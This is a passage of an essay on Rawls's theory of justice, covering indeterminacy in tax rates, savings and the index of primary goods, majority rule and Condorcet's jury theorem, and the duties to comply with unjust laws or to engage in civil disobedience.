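Even this much knowledge rules out some rates. Whatever e is, a 30 per cent rate would raise less revenue than a 40 per cent rate, and a 95 per cent rate would raise less than an 87 per cent rate. If the formula captures everything relevant, the legislature should choose a rate between 40 and 87 per cent. The combined American top rate in 2011 was about 42.5 per cent, which is inside this range but would be best only if e were about 0.9.

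Rawls would say that the rates in the range are equally just because ideal legislators could choose any of them. But if e is in fact 0.25, a rate of 40 per cent raises about a quarter less for the least advantaged than 73 per cent would, and they are worse off by that amount. The difference principle requires the greatest benefit to them, so 40 per cent falls short even if nobody can prove it because we don't know e.

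Rawls's phrase "at least not clearly unjust" describes what we can know, just as "not clearly guilty" describes the evidence against a defendant, not whether he did it. Yet Rawls concluded that justice itself is indeterminate where it is unclear what ideal legislators would choose. Whether this follows depends on who finds it unclear. If the legislators themselves cannot choose, his conclusion may follow, since he defined just laws by their choice. But if they would choose a rate of 73 per cent, then that is the just rate even if we can't work it out.

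If the legislators have all the relevant true information, as on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, they know e, and evidential indeterminacy does not make more than one law just. Rawls could instead give them only the evidence their society has, and the range would then be a real range of just laws. This has some appeal because citizens need a standard they can use, and it seems harsh to call a parliament's tax unjust because of a fact nobody could have discovered. But the standard would then change with the economic evidence. Suppose that in 2024 everyone accepted an elasticity of 0.2, and a parliament set its top rate at 77 per cent. If everyone then accepted the long-run estimate of 0.5 in 2025, the same tax would go from just to unjust without any change in its effects on anyone. It seems more natural to say that the parliament made a reasonable mistake.

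A standard that depends on the available evidence would also reward legislatures for lacking evidence. A legislature that wanted to keep its top tax rate at 40 per cent could preserve a wide range of just laws by no longer publishing tax data. Rawls could answer that the range depends on the evidence a legislature could reasonably obtain, not on what it has. This amendment seems necessary. It would require governments to collect and publish data, and perhaps to phase in large tax changes so that researchers can measure the results. Under either standard, better evidence should narrow the range of just laws.

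Legislators may be able to narrow the range even before they have better evidence. In the table, a rate of 57 per cent never raises less than 79 per cent of the possible revenue, while each of the other three could raise less than 60 per cent. A cautious legislator who had no idea which value of e was right would have a good reason to choose 57 per cent. Another legislator might think that 0.25 was by far the most likely value and choose 73 per cent. Rawls gave legislators no rule for choosing when they are unsure of the facts, so they could agree on all the evidence and still vote for different rates.

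## What the principles leave open even with full evidence

Even if a legislature knew exactly how each tax and benefit policy would affect everyone's prospects, it might still be unable to work out which policy was just. In §54 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that doubt can come from the principles themselves as well as from complicated evidence, because the principles "may leave open a range of options". His two examples of this indeterminacy of principle were how much a society should save for later generations and how important self-respect is in judging how well off people are.

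The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), reviewing Rawls's book in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, accepted that philosophers need not supply numerical tax rates. But he thought they should supply the rule that turns any given set of facts into a tax schedule. The formula for the top rate of income tax is such a rule, since anyone who knows the elasticity can work out the rate. Rawls's two examples fail Arrow's test because even a legislator with all the facts would have no complete rule to apply to them.

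### Saving for later generations

Rawls's just savings principle determines how much each generation owes the next, and the difference principle applies only within that limit. He counted investment in machines, education and knowledge as saving, as well as money put aside.

The parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to. In §44, Rawls has them draw up a schedule of savings rates by balancing what they would be willing to save for their children against what they would feel entitled to expect from their parents. A poor society needs to save only a little, and a richer one can save more. Once just institutions are secure, people only have to maintain them, and net saving may fall to zero.

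This reasoning excludes two extremes that Arrow describes. A utilitarian who gives future people equal weight would have the present generation save nearly everything, since it is a tiny fraction of everyone who will live over thousands of years. Applying the difference principle across generations has the opposite result. The first generation loses from any saving, and nobody can pay it back, so the best rule for the worst-off generation is likely to save nothing. If technology makes later generations richer anyway, the first generation might even be allowed to wear out its machines without replacing them.

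Arrow noted an exception when population grows and technology stands still. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and the country's capital is worth three years of output, people must save 3 per cent of output to keep capital per person from falling. Here the difference principle would give an exact saving rate, but Rawls did not want to use it for this purpose.

Rawls avoided a zero rate of saving by assuming that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants. Arrow asked why the parties should care about family but feel neither envy nor loyalty to a nation or tribe. He also pointed out that if concern for one's own children were the only reason to save, people without children should presumably pay nothing towards schools.

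Rawls later added that the parties must choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This seems a better argument than his earlier one from family feeling, since nobody would want to inherit the results of centuries without saving. But it doesn't determine a single savings rate. If people at some level of wealth could reasonably live with a rate of 5 per cent or 10 per cent, and would have been glad for their ancestors to follow either, the principle permits both.

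Even if economists discovered exactly what a 10 per cent saving rate would cost people now and give their grandchildren, that would not settle how large a sacrifice the grandchildren can fairly claim.

The savings rate also affects what the poor receive now. One per cent of national income, shared equally among the poorest tenth of the population, gives each of them 10 per cent of the average income. If a parliament saves that money instead, each of them loses that amount. Because the principles permit a range of savings rates, they also permit a range of minimum incomes, even if everyone agrees about how people respond to taxes.

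### The weight of self-respect

Rawls's second example concerns the index of primary goods. So far, "the least advantaged" has meant the people with the lowest incomes, but Rawls wanted the difference principle eventually to take account of the social bases of self-respect as well. These are features of institutions that people normally need to have a sense of their own worth, so a legislator can judge them without finding out how each person feels.

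Suppose a government can help its poorest citizens in two ways. Policy A pays a larger benefit, but officials inspect recipients' homes and publish their names. Policy B pays a smaller benefit without inspections or a public list. Legislators score the recipients' income and self-respect in points, with no upper limit. Policy A scores 100 for income and 60 for self-respect, and Policy B scores 90 and 80.

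Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, explains why these numbers do not always show which option is better. If one option offers at least as much of every primary good as another, and more of at least one, it is clearly better. When each option offers more of something, people need an index to compare them, and Wolff complains that Rawls glossed over this problem by relying on intuition to construct one.

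The simplest index is a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on income and 1 − *w* is the weight on self-respect, the policies score

A: 100*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 40*w*

B: 90*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 + 10*w*

A scores higher when 30*w* is more than 20, so when *w* is more than two thirds.

Rawls said that the weight should depend on the general features of the society and on what it would be rational for its least favoured members to want. Where many people can barely afford food, income should presumably count for more. Where accepting help carries a heavy stigma, self-respect should. Suppose that after considering all this, legislators can reasonably choose any weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The table adds a Policy C, with a few inspections, which gives 93 for income and 65 for self-respect:

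| Weight on income | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 85 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 86 | 81.8 |
| 0.7 | 88 | 87 | 84.6 |
| 0.8 | 92 | 88 | 87.4 |

The difference principle permits both A and B, because each is best at some reasonable weight. C is a compromise between them, with more self-respect than A and more income than B, but both beat it at every weight in the table. The principle therefore excludes C, even though nobody can name the correct weight.

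More evidence could remove some of the doubt about the weight. Interviews might show that the public list harms people much more than officials had thought, which would lower the score for A or narrow the range of reasonable weights. But if legislators with all such evidence could still reasonably choose 0.5 or 0.8, nothing else in Rawls's theory would make one of them correct, because he defined just laws by what such legislators would choose.

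The weight given to income can also affect who counts as least advantaged. Suppose farm workers have 60 for income and 90 for self-respect, while cleaners have 80 and 50. If income has a weight of 0.5, the farm workers score 75 and the cleaners 65, so the cleaners are worse off. At 0.8, the farm workers score 66 and the cleaners 74, so the farm workers are worse off. Rawls thought legislators would need detailed weights only for the worst-off group, because better-off groups often have more of every primary good. That is plausible for cleaners and surgeons, but it fails when two groups near the bottom are badly off in different ways.

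### Why A and B are not tied

This does not show that A and B are equally good for the poor. If they were, any improvement to A would make it better than B. Suppose the government finds a little more money and raises A's income score from 100 to 101. The improved policy is better than A at every weight, but at a weight of 0.5 it scores only 80.5, while B scores 85. A would need an income score above 110 to beat B at every reasonable weight.

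Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. They often use it to show that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither seems to be at least as good as the other (*Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Incomparability differs from incommensurability. Incommensurable things "lack a common measure" (Chang, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, 2013). Income and self-respect may lack one, but people can still compare two policies that affect both, for example when one policy is better in both respects.

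*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this argument does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and losing one more hair need not settle the question. Similarly, it may be vague whether A is better than B, even after the extra point of income is added. Gustafsson (2013) also concludes that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

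The example with weights fits the vagueness view fairly well, because every exact weight gives an exact result and only the choice of weight is unsettled. But Rawls does not have to decide between vagueness and incomparability. Both views allow the only conclusion he needs, which is that A and B are not tied and neither is definitely better.

### Incomplete rankings and "equally just"

Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepted incomplete rankings of justice, in which people can say which arrangement is more just in some cases but not in all. Someone can judge that a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what a perfect picture would look like. Sen concluded that people should get rid of injustices they can recognise instead of looking for perfect justice.

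The ranking of the three benefit policies is incomplete in this way. A and B are both better than C, but neither is better than the other. Someone who accepts this has a good reason to reject C and can put off deciding between A and B. Rawls could accept this without giving up his account of a perfectly just society, since an ideal can also be incomplete.

An incomplete ranking does not by itself settle which policies are permitted. One possible rule permits any policy that no other policy beats at every weight. Suppose Policy D gives 93 for income and 73 for self-respect. The rule permits D, because D scores 83 to A's 80 when the weight on income is 0.5, and 89 to B's 88 when it is 0.8. Yet D is never the best of the three, because B beats it at every weight below 0.7 and A beats it at every weight above 0.65.

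Rawls said a law is in the range if rational legislators could reasonably favour it. No legislator who has settled on a weight could favour D on this index. But a legislator who thinks no exact weight is right might choose D because it avoids doing badly by either standard. Rawls's wording seems to allow for both kinds of legislator, so it does not settle whether D is in the range. The answer matters because parliaments often pass compromises like D.

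A and B are "equally just" only in the sense that both are permitted, like the sales tax and the income tax. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) asks whether it matters whether anything is just, or only which things are juster than others. He notes that a complete ranking of the available options would be enough to make good choices, even without a line between just and unjust. If only the ranking mattered, "equally just" would have to mean tied, which A and B are not. Rawls also needs the idea that a law can be just without being juster than every alternative.

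This kind of justice depends on what else the government could do. B remains just, but the original A stops being just once the government can afford the improved version, because the poor could then have more income without losing anything.

### Theorems about the index

Arrow's more basic objection to the index was that combining primary goods, as long as there is more than one, is in principle as hard as comparing the well-being of different people. Economists had long doubted that anyone could make such comparisons, and primary goods were supposed to avoid the need for them. Arrow also argued that if Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could do the same.

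Kenneth Arrow gave the example of a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about 4,000 dollars a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. With the same income as them, the haemophiliac is plainly worse off. If Rawls adds health to the list of primary goods to account for this, he has to say how much health is worth how much money.

As Arrow granted, the difference principle only requires ranking people as better or worse off. One might hope that an index likewise requires only a ranking for each good, so that it would be enough to know that people have more self-respect under B than under A, without knowing how much more.

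That hope fails. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, published an impossibility result for Rawls's theory, and a simple theorem about two goods shows how such results can arise. Call a pair of amounts, one of income and one of self-respect, a bundle, and suppose an index has to meet three conditions:

1. It ranks every pair of bundles, with ties allowed, and the rankings are consistent. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
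2. A bundle with more of both goods is better.
3. Only the order of the amounts of each good matters. Replacing self-respect scores of 60 and 80 with 1 and 2, or with 5 and 500, does not change the ranking.

The only indexes that meet all three conditions rank bundles by a single good whenever two goods conflict. One kind always ranks the bundle with more income higher, no matter how small the difference in income or how large the loss of self-respect. The other does the same for self-respect.

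In any conflict, one bundle has more income and the other has more self-respect. Because only the order of the numbers matters, we can replace the numbers in one conflict with those in any other without changing the result. So the index must either always rank the bundle with more income higher, always rank the one with more self-respect higher, or always rank the two equally.

Conflicts between income and self-respect cannot all be ties. Let X be (3, 1), Y be (2, 3) and Z be (1, 2), with income listed first and self-respect second. X has more income but less self-respect than Y and Z, so if every conflict were a tie, X would tie with both, and Y and Z would have to tie with each other. But Y has more of both goods than Z, so Y must be better. Hence one good decides every conflict.

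James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first is more valuable than any amount of the second. Rawls gave liberty something like this status, but only once a society is rich enough to make the liberties effective. Neither income nor self-respect seems to trump the other. It would be absurd to accept any amount of humiliation for one extra pound a year, and nearly as absurd to keep people in poverty for a slight gain in self-respect.

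### Replies open to Rawls

The third condition is the easiest to reject because legislators know more than the order of the amounts. They can find out how large a benefit is, what it buys and how badly an inspection treats people. The weighted average uses this information, which is why it can give both goods some influence. But legislators must then choose a scale as well as a weight. If each point of self-respect had stood for twice as much, A would have 30 points and B would have 40, and A would win at any weight above one half instead of two thirds.

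In a later essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls said that the parties in the original position need not fix the weights in detail. They choose the general form of the index and some limits on it, such as the priority of liberty, and people at the later stages fill in the rest as they learn more about their society. The limits come from two interests he attributed to all citizens, one in developing their sense of justice and the other in developing their ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. These interests explain why liberty ranks above income, but they are much less help in weighing income against self-respect, since people need both for the same purposes. Rawls said that he was leaving the index for the general case aside.

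Another reply is to give up the first condition and let some pairs of bundles go unranked. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, argued that Rawls had given no adequate directions for building the index, although the difference principle has no content without one. He proposed a version that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering leaves some questions unanswered, which Rawls had already accepted in §54, so Gibbard's version would not satisfy Arrow's demand for a complete rule.

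Rawls could also count income alone, as he did in the 1982 essay to keep his examples simple. That leaves no other goods to weigh against income, but the principle would then favour A even if all the poor preferred B and nobody else minded which policy the government adopted. Gibbard had shown that this version conflicts with the Pareto principle, which favours changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Rawls did not think the conflict serious, because the Pareto principle is subordinate in his theory. But counting income alone seems a poor reason to inspect people's homes, and Rawls did not regard income as the whole of the index.

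Rawls's best reply may be that the problem is smaller than the example suggests. He thought that in a just society, people's self-respect would rest mainly on having the same basic rights and liberties as everyone else, not on their incomes. The first principle already guarantees this equality. If he was right, the choice between benefit policies doesn't affect most of the self-respect that institutions can provide, and the difference principle has to weigh only the rest.

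The philosopher Charles Taylor would still have thought Rawls's index of primary goods misguided. In *The diversity of goods*, he argued that neither utilitarianism nor a theory based on an ideal contract can do justice to all the goods that matter in politics, and that such theories look exact only because they leave out what cannot be calculated. This objection is strong against an index with one precise set of weights but weaker against one that gives only a range. Taylor also wanted politics to take account of goods such as citizens' self-government, which he thought valuable apart from its effects on welfare or rights. Rawls deliberately excluded ideals of the best way to live from the index because citizens disagree about them.

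### Using one weight for many laws

A legislature that may choose any weight on income from 0.5 to 0.8 should not choose a new one for every bill. Suppose it starts with B, at 90 for income and 80 for self-respect, and replaces it with A, at 100 and 60. This is an improvement at a weight of 0.8. The next year it abolishes the inspections and cuts the benefit, which leaves the poor with 89 and 80. At a weight of 0.5 this is also an improvement, because the score rises from 80 to 84.5. But the poor now have less income than under B and the same self-respect, so they are worse off at every weight in the range, although each change was an improvement at the weight used to judge it.

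The legislature could avoid this by comparing the new policy with every feasible alternative, including B, not just with the law it replaces. It could also settle on a weight and keep to it until conditions change. Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure as a whole, and he wanted a single public index for comparing everyone's position. Both ideas suggest that a legislature should judge its laws together. The principles leave it free to choose a weight within the range, but the poor may end up worse off if it doesn't apply that weight consistently.

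## What a majority vote settles

Legislators who agree about all the evidence can still give different weights to income and self-respect, and Rawls's principles don't show whose weighting is right. The country must pay its poorest citizens some benefit while they disagree. In §54 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls said that a majority vote can settle such questions, as long as the law stays within the permitted range.

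Rawls defended majority rule only as the best available way to get just and effective laws. He did not think that whatever a majority wants is right. Majority rule gives citizens equal votes, and if a minority could decide instead, there would be no obvious way to pick which minority. It requires that people can speak and organise freely, and that rich and poor have a roughly equal chance to influence politics.

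Rawls wrote that the fundamental test of any procedure is "the justice of its likely results" (quoted in Estlund, *One Person, at Least One Vote?*). By that test, a country might do better to give extra votes to people with better judgment, as John Stuart Mill proposed for educated citizens. Rawls allowed that such a scheme could be perfectly just, as Mladenović (2022) points out in *Considerations on democracy in Rawls's A Theory of Justice*. But Rawls also valued equal political rights for their effect on citizens. Someone who expects to vote has a reason to form political opinions, and an equal vote under the constitution supports her sense of her own worth.

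### Political settlement

Rawls called his rule for choices within the range the principle of political settlement. It applies if, as far as anyone can tell, rational legislators conscientiously following the principles of justice could reasonably favour the law that passed. The majority's decision is then "practically authoritative, though not definitive".

Of the two benefit policies discussed earlier, Policy A pays more, but officials inspect recipients' homes and publish their names. Policy B pays less and involves no inspections or public list. If parliament adopts B by 60 votes to 40, the vote is practically authoritative because it settles what people must do. Officials must pay the smaller benefit without inspecting homes, and taxpayers who wanted A must help fund B. But the vote does not settle which policy is better. The 40 may keep arguing for A, and if they win the next election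 and enact it, A will be just for the same reason that B was.

This is why Rawls spoke of quasi-pure rather than pure procedural justice. Unlike a gambler who has lost fair bets, a legislator who voted for A still has a reason to think the result should have been different, because she gives income a weight of 0.8, and A is better at that weight. But she cannot prove to her fellow citizens, from principles they share, that 0.8 is the right weight. She may think poverty is worse than shame for a religious reason, which they need not accept.

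In §31, Rawls said that a law within the range is just once a legislature has properly enacted it. In §54, he said that the vote does not literally define the right result. The two statements are consistent if a law can be just without being the best one. For example, if a parliament picks a tax rate slightly below the best one, the tax might still be sufficiently just for the vote to settle the matter. It is harder to say what the vote fails to define when the weight really is open from 0.5 to 0.8, because then there is no best policy. Rawls could reply that the vote only picks one of two acceptable policies, so A does not become the wrong policy when B wins.

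### Three tests for the permitted range

Political settlement depends on knowing which laws are in the range, and Rawls gave three different tests for this. They need names, although he did not give them any:

- The constraint test, from §31, admits a law that is compatible with all the constraints of the theory.
- The majority test, from §54, admits a law that most ideal legislators would favour.
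- The reasonableness test, also from §54, admits a law that ideal legislators could reasonably favour.

Suppose that, of 100 ideal legislators, 60 give income a weight of 0.5 and 40 give it 0.8. The 60 prefer B, which scores 85 to A's 80 at their weight, and the 40 prefer A. So B passes the majority test and A fails it. But A passes the reasonableness test, because 0.8 is a reasonable weight, and the constraint test, because no constraint in the theory rules that weight out. If an actual parliament enacted A, the majority test would count against a law that 40 perfectly conscientious legislators would have voted for.

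On Rawls's wording, a law might fail the majority test and still be just. He wrote that a law is "sufficiently just, or at least not unjust" *if* most ideal legislators would favour it, not *only if* they would. But he also wrote that people who criticise a law try to show that the ideal procedure would not have chosen it, and critics of A could show that.

With three or more bills, the majority test runs into further trouble. If the ideal legislators split 40–35–25, no bill has a majority and none passes the test. Voting on two bills at a time does not always help. Suppose there is money for a school, a clinic or new housing, and a third of the legislators hold each of these rankings:

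| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | School | Clinic | Housing |
| Second third | Clinic | Housing | School |
| Last third | Housing | School | Clinic |

Suppose two thirds of legislators prefer a school to a clinic, two thirds prefer the clinic to housing, and two thirds prefer the housing to the school. Whether most of them favour the school then depends on what they compare it with. Rawls mentioned in a footnote that majority rule can produce cycles like this, though he thought it a worse defect that majorities can violate liberty.

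The reasonableness test avoids these problems, since all three bills could pass it. It may be too generous, however, when legislators disagree about facts. In the earlier tax example, a top rate of 73 per cent raises the most money for the least advantaged if e, the elasticity of taxable income, is 0.25. If the evidence allows any value from 0.1 to 1, a legislator could reasonably favour a rate of 40 per cent. The three tests then compare as follows:

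| Test | Policy A, which 40 of 100 ideal legislators favour | A top rate of 40 per cent, when e is in fact 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Admits it | Excludes it, if the tax must really do the most for the least advantaged |
| Majority | Excludes it, if majority support is necessary | Depends on how many legislators would favour it |
| Reasonableness | Admits it | Admits it |

The tax example depends on whether ideal legislators know e. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading they do, but in §54 Rawls wrote that even rational legislators would often disagree, because the social facts are ambiguous and no legislator knows everything the others know. Such legislators might well not know e.

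Rawls said that even the ideal legislature is an imperfect procedure that can pass an unjust law by mistake. A just law therefore cannot simply be whatever that legislature would enact, although this definition would make it easier to see why several tax rates could be in the range. Perhaps the best reading is that the principles determine which laws are just, as far as anything does, and that the ideal legislature's choice is our best guide to what they require. The reasonableness test is then a separate test of which votes citizens should treat as settling the matter. On this reading, a vote for a 40 per cent tax rate might be authoritative in practice even though a better-informed legislature would have rejected the rate as unjust.

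### Votes as evidence

Each of Rawls's ideal legislators votes for the law she thinks fits the principles best, rather than bargaining for her constituents. Rawls said that the result gives an estimate of which law fits best. He gave no extra weight to the votes of more confident legislators. He doubted that they are right more often, since some people are confident only because they have missed the complications.

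Rawls assessed how good the estimate is by turning to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out. Suppose a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose also that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is more than one half, and that the votes are independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Then a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

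With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. The chance of this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.55, that comes to about 57 per cent, slightly better than one voter alone. For 101 voters, at least 51 must be right, and the chance is

P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, adding the terms from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. If p is 0.55, P is about 84 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority of such voters passes 80 per cent once there are 71 of them. If each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, it takes 1,771.

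MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* explains that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so the best jury has one member. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. Mladenović reports that Condorcet doubted voters in a democracy would be competent enough. His doubt might be justified for a parliament whose members had all learned the same false theory of wages.

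Rawls also warned that legislators talk to one another before they vote, so their votes are not independent, and "the simpler sorts of probabilistic reasoning do not apply". The problem would remain even if they voted secretly and never met because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, voters who share evidence tend to be right or wrong together.

For example, suppose all 101 legislators rely on the same economic forecast. The forecast is sound two times in three, and each legislator then has a 65 per cent chance of being right. When it is misleading, the chance falls to 35 per cent. Each legislator is still right 55 per cent of the time overall. But the majority is right only about 67 per cent of the time, even with ten thousand legislators, because it is nearly always wrong when the forecast is misleading.

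Considering the sound and misleading forecasts separately does not rescue the theorem. The votes may be independent once we hold the forecast fixed, but when the forecast is misleading, each legislator is wrong more often than right, and the theorem then implies that the majority is probably wrong too. According to the encyclopedia, independence and competence are in tension, and real decisions rarely satisfy both.

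In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund goes further and says there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to democracy. He thinks democracy needs only a modest tendency to get things right, and that discussion can supply it. Rawls had a similar view. His ideal legislators are impartial, so they do not need discussion to correct biases, but they can still learn from one another. Suppose one legislator knows that her city has no land left to build on, and another knows that landlords there raised rents after the last housing subsidy. Together they have good reason to think a new subsidy would go mostly to landlords. After they talk, their votes are less independent, but each is more likely to be right.

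### Where there is nothing to estimate

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. That option must also be correct before anyone votes, because a majority cannot be good at finding the right law if a law is right only because the majority chose it.

Many political questions meet this condition. A flat school charge either leaves unskilled workers worse off than an income tax would or it doesn't, and e has some value whether or not economists know it. Votes can therefore be evidence about both, though they may be poor evidence. If the available data are compatible with any value of e from 0.1 to 1, having more legislators vote doesn't provide more data.

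If any weight from 0.5 to 0.8 is permissible and neither A nor B is definitely better, it makes no sense to suppose that each legislator has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better policy. A vote of 60 to 40 for B then shows which policy most legislators prefer, and a vote of 90 to 10 would be no stronger evidence that B is the just policy.

Whether A and B are both in the range still has a right answer, and legislators could vote on that. But a vote between A and B is on a different question. A legislator who thinks both policies are permissible must still choose one, and so must a legislator who thinks that publishing the names of the poor is a serious injustice. Votes are counted the same way whatever the reasons behind them, so citizens cannot tell from the result whether the majority was estimating what justice requires or choosing between equally just laws.

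### Unjust laws that bind

If the majority makes a mistake and passes an unjust law, citizens may still have to obey it. Rawls discussed this in §53, on the assumption that the society is nearly just. Its laws then fall into three zones:

| Zone | Example | What citizens owe |
|---|---|---|
| Within the permitted range | A sales tax with a rebate, or a progressive income tax | Compliance with a just law |
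| Unjust, but within certain limits | A flat school charge that takes too much from unskilled workers | Compliance, though they may oppose it by legal means |
| Too unjust to bind | A tax on the members of one church | No duty to comply |

The first zone is fairly straightforward. Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have promised anything. People who have taken public office, or used the system to advance their interests, also owe their fellow citizens a fair return.

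The duty to obey unjust laws follows less directly. Citizens must support a just constitution, and such a constitution has to use some form of majority rule. Majorities make mistakes, through ignorance or self-interest, but a person who obeyed only when she agreed with the majority would not be accepting majority rule. Rawls argued that free people would still agree to a procedure that could go against them. In his account, the delegates to the constitutional convention have no feasible procedure that always decides in their favour, and having no agreed procedure would be worse, so they accept the risk of suffering from one another's errors.

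For Rawls, the duty to comply with unjust laws passed by a majority holds only under certain conditions. The burden of those laws must be spread more or less evenly over different groups in the long run, and no particular law may be too great a hardship. Suppose a parliament passes six unjust laws in twelve years. The burden is shared if two harm farmers, two harm tenants and two harm shopkeepers, but not if all six harm the same immigrant community. Rawls thought that the duty to comply was "problematic" for a minority that had suffered injustice for many years. He also held that nobody has to accept the denial of their own or anyone else's basic liberties, since delegates bound by the first principle could not have agreed to it.

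The first condition fits awkwardly with the difference principle. Farmers and shopkeepers may take turns losing from bad laws, but every violation of the difference principle leaves the least advantaged with less than they could have had. Rawls could reply that a small flat charge is no great hardship, and that people sometimes move out of the poorest group. That seems a fair answer for one charge. But a family that stays poor through ten such laws looks much more like his permanent minority, and it is not clear why its members should still have a duty to comply.

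Within these limits, Rawls added a duty of civility. Citizens should not use every fault in their institutions as an excuse to break the law, or exploit the loopholes that any system of rules will have. A shopkeeper who thinks the school charge is slightly unfair should not register his business abroad to avoid it.

### Complying without agreeing

A citizen who pays the flat charge need not think it just. Rawls wrote that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority but "do not submit their judgment to it". She may pay the charge and still write to the newspapers calling it unjust. She would be at fault only if she thought her letter excused her from paying.

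Mladenović contrasts Rawls with Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Both saw voting as a judgment about the common good or justice, not an expression of private interests. But Rousseau concluded that a citizen on the losing side should accept that she was wrong. Some writers have used Condorcet's theorem to defend this conclusion.

The theorem supports Rousseau in favourable cases. Suppose 101 legislators vote 60 to 41, each is right 55 per cent of the time, and their votes are independent. Suppose also that the two answers seemed equally likely before the vote. Each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.55/0.45. A lead of 19 makes those odds about 45 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance, which gives anyone in the minority a strong reason to change her mind. With a vote of 51 to 50, the chance would be only 55 per cent.

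But if all the legislators relied on the forecast that misleads one time in three, the majority would have only about a 67 per cent chance of being right, even with the vote of 60 to 41. A legislator who had discovered the error in the forecast could reasonably ignore the count. If the vote was between two policies in the permitted range and neither was better, the losing side was not mistaken.

Rawls made the same point by comparing legislatures with markets. In the ideal market that economists describe, buyers and sellers pursue their own advantage and the outcome is always efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Even a trader who has done badly must therefore admit that the outcome is efficient. An outvoted citizen need not admit that a law is just, because even an ideal legislature cannot guarantee justice.

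### Civil disobedience

Usually, a citizen who thinks a law unjust should argue, organise and vote against it. Rawls also defended civil disobedience, which he defined as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. It is a political act because it appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Members of the taxed church might announce that they will not pay and invite reporters to watch them refuse. They might also trespass by sitting down in a tax office, since protesters need not break the law they oppose.

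In §57, Rawls gave three conditions for justified civil disobedience in a nearly just society:

1. The injustice is substantial and clear. It will normally be a serious violation of the basic liberties or a blatant denial of fair opportunity.
2. The protesters have already made the normal appeals to the majority in good faith, and these have failed.
3. If several groups have an equally good case, they limit their protests so that together they do not damage respect for a just constitution.

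Rawls meant these conditions as presumptions, not strict rules. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, the minority would not have to spend years petitioning before breaking the law. Rawls suggested that the groups could meet the third condition by forming an alliance and coordinating their protests, which he thought difficult but not impossible. Even protesters who meet all three conditions should ask whether breaking the law is wise, since it may only provoke the majority.

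Rawls thought protesters should be willing to accept the legal penalty because facing it helps convince others that they are sincere and respect the law in general. He did not think they deserve the penalty, and he thought courts should consider their motives and sometimes reduce or suspend the sentence. By contrast, a soldier who refuses an order to shoot prisoners need not be making a public appeal. Rawls called this conscientious refusal, and the soldier does not have to obey while he waits for a higher authority to hear his case.

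Rawls thought that people should not normally use civil disobedience against a tax law unless it clearly attacks a basic liberty, because violations of the difference principle are hard to prove. This is sensible advice about a dispute over e, but it is less satisfying for a family that has stayed poor through ten unjust laws. The family may have little duty to comply, but if they refuse to pay, the majority can honestly reply that economists disagree. Their best case may be that poverty has deprived them of fair opportunity or political influence, since those wrongs are sometimes easier to show.

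Rawls held that each citizen must decide for herself when to disobey and cannot hand that responsibility to a court or legislature. Critics may say this invites anarchy, but she must base her decision on the shared principles of justice, not on her own interests, and she may get it wrong. Rawls compared citizens to scientists, who judge theories by common standards without an official to rule on the answer. The comparison is more reassuring about a church tax than about a wealth tax. A government has to know this year whether people will pay and cannot leave the question open for decades, as scientists can.

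## Which questions the constitution removes from the legislature

A parliament may not single out the members of one church for a tax, however badly it needs the money, because the first principle forbids such a law. Rawls wanted the constitution to state limits like this one in advance. But most laws that affect a basic liberty limit it without abolishing it for anyone. For example, they set hours for street marches, stop newspapers from printing a suspect's confession before his trial, or cap what a candidate may spend on an election. Whether a majority may pass such laws depends on how far each liberty extends and what happens when two liberties conflict.

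### Regulating and restricting

In §32 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished regulating a liberty from restricting it. A rule that speakers at a meeting take turns regulates free speech, because nobody could follow the discussion without it and it favours no opinion. A law against arguing for atheism restricts free speech, because it forbids people to express a particular view. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), a lecture he expanded for publication, Rawls admitted overlooking this distinction at crucial points in the book.

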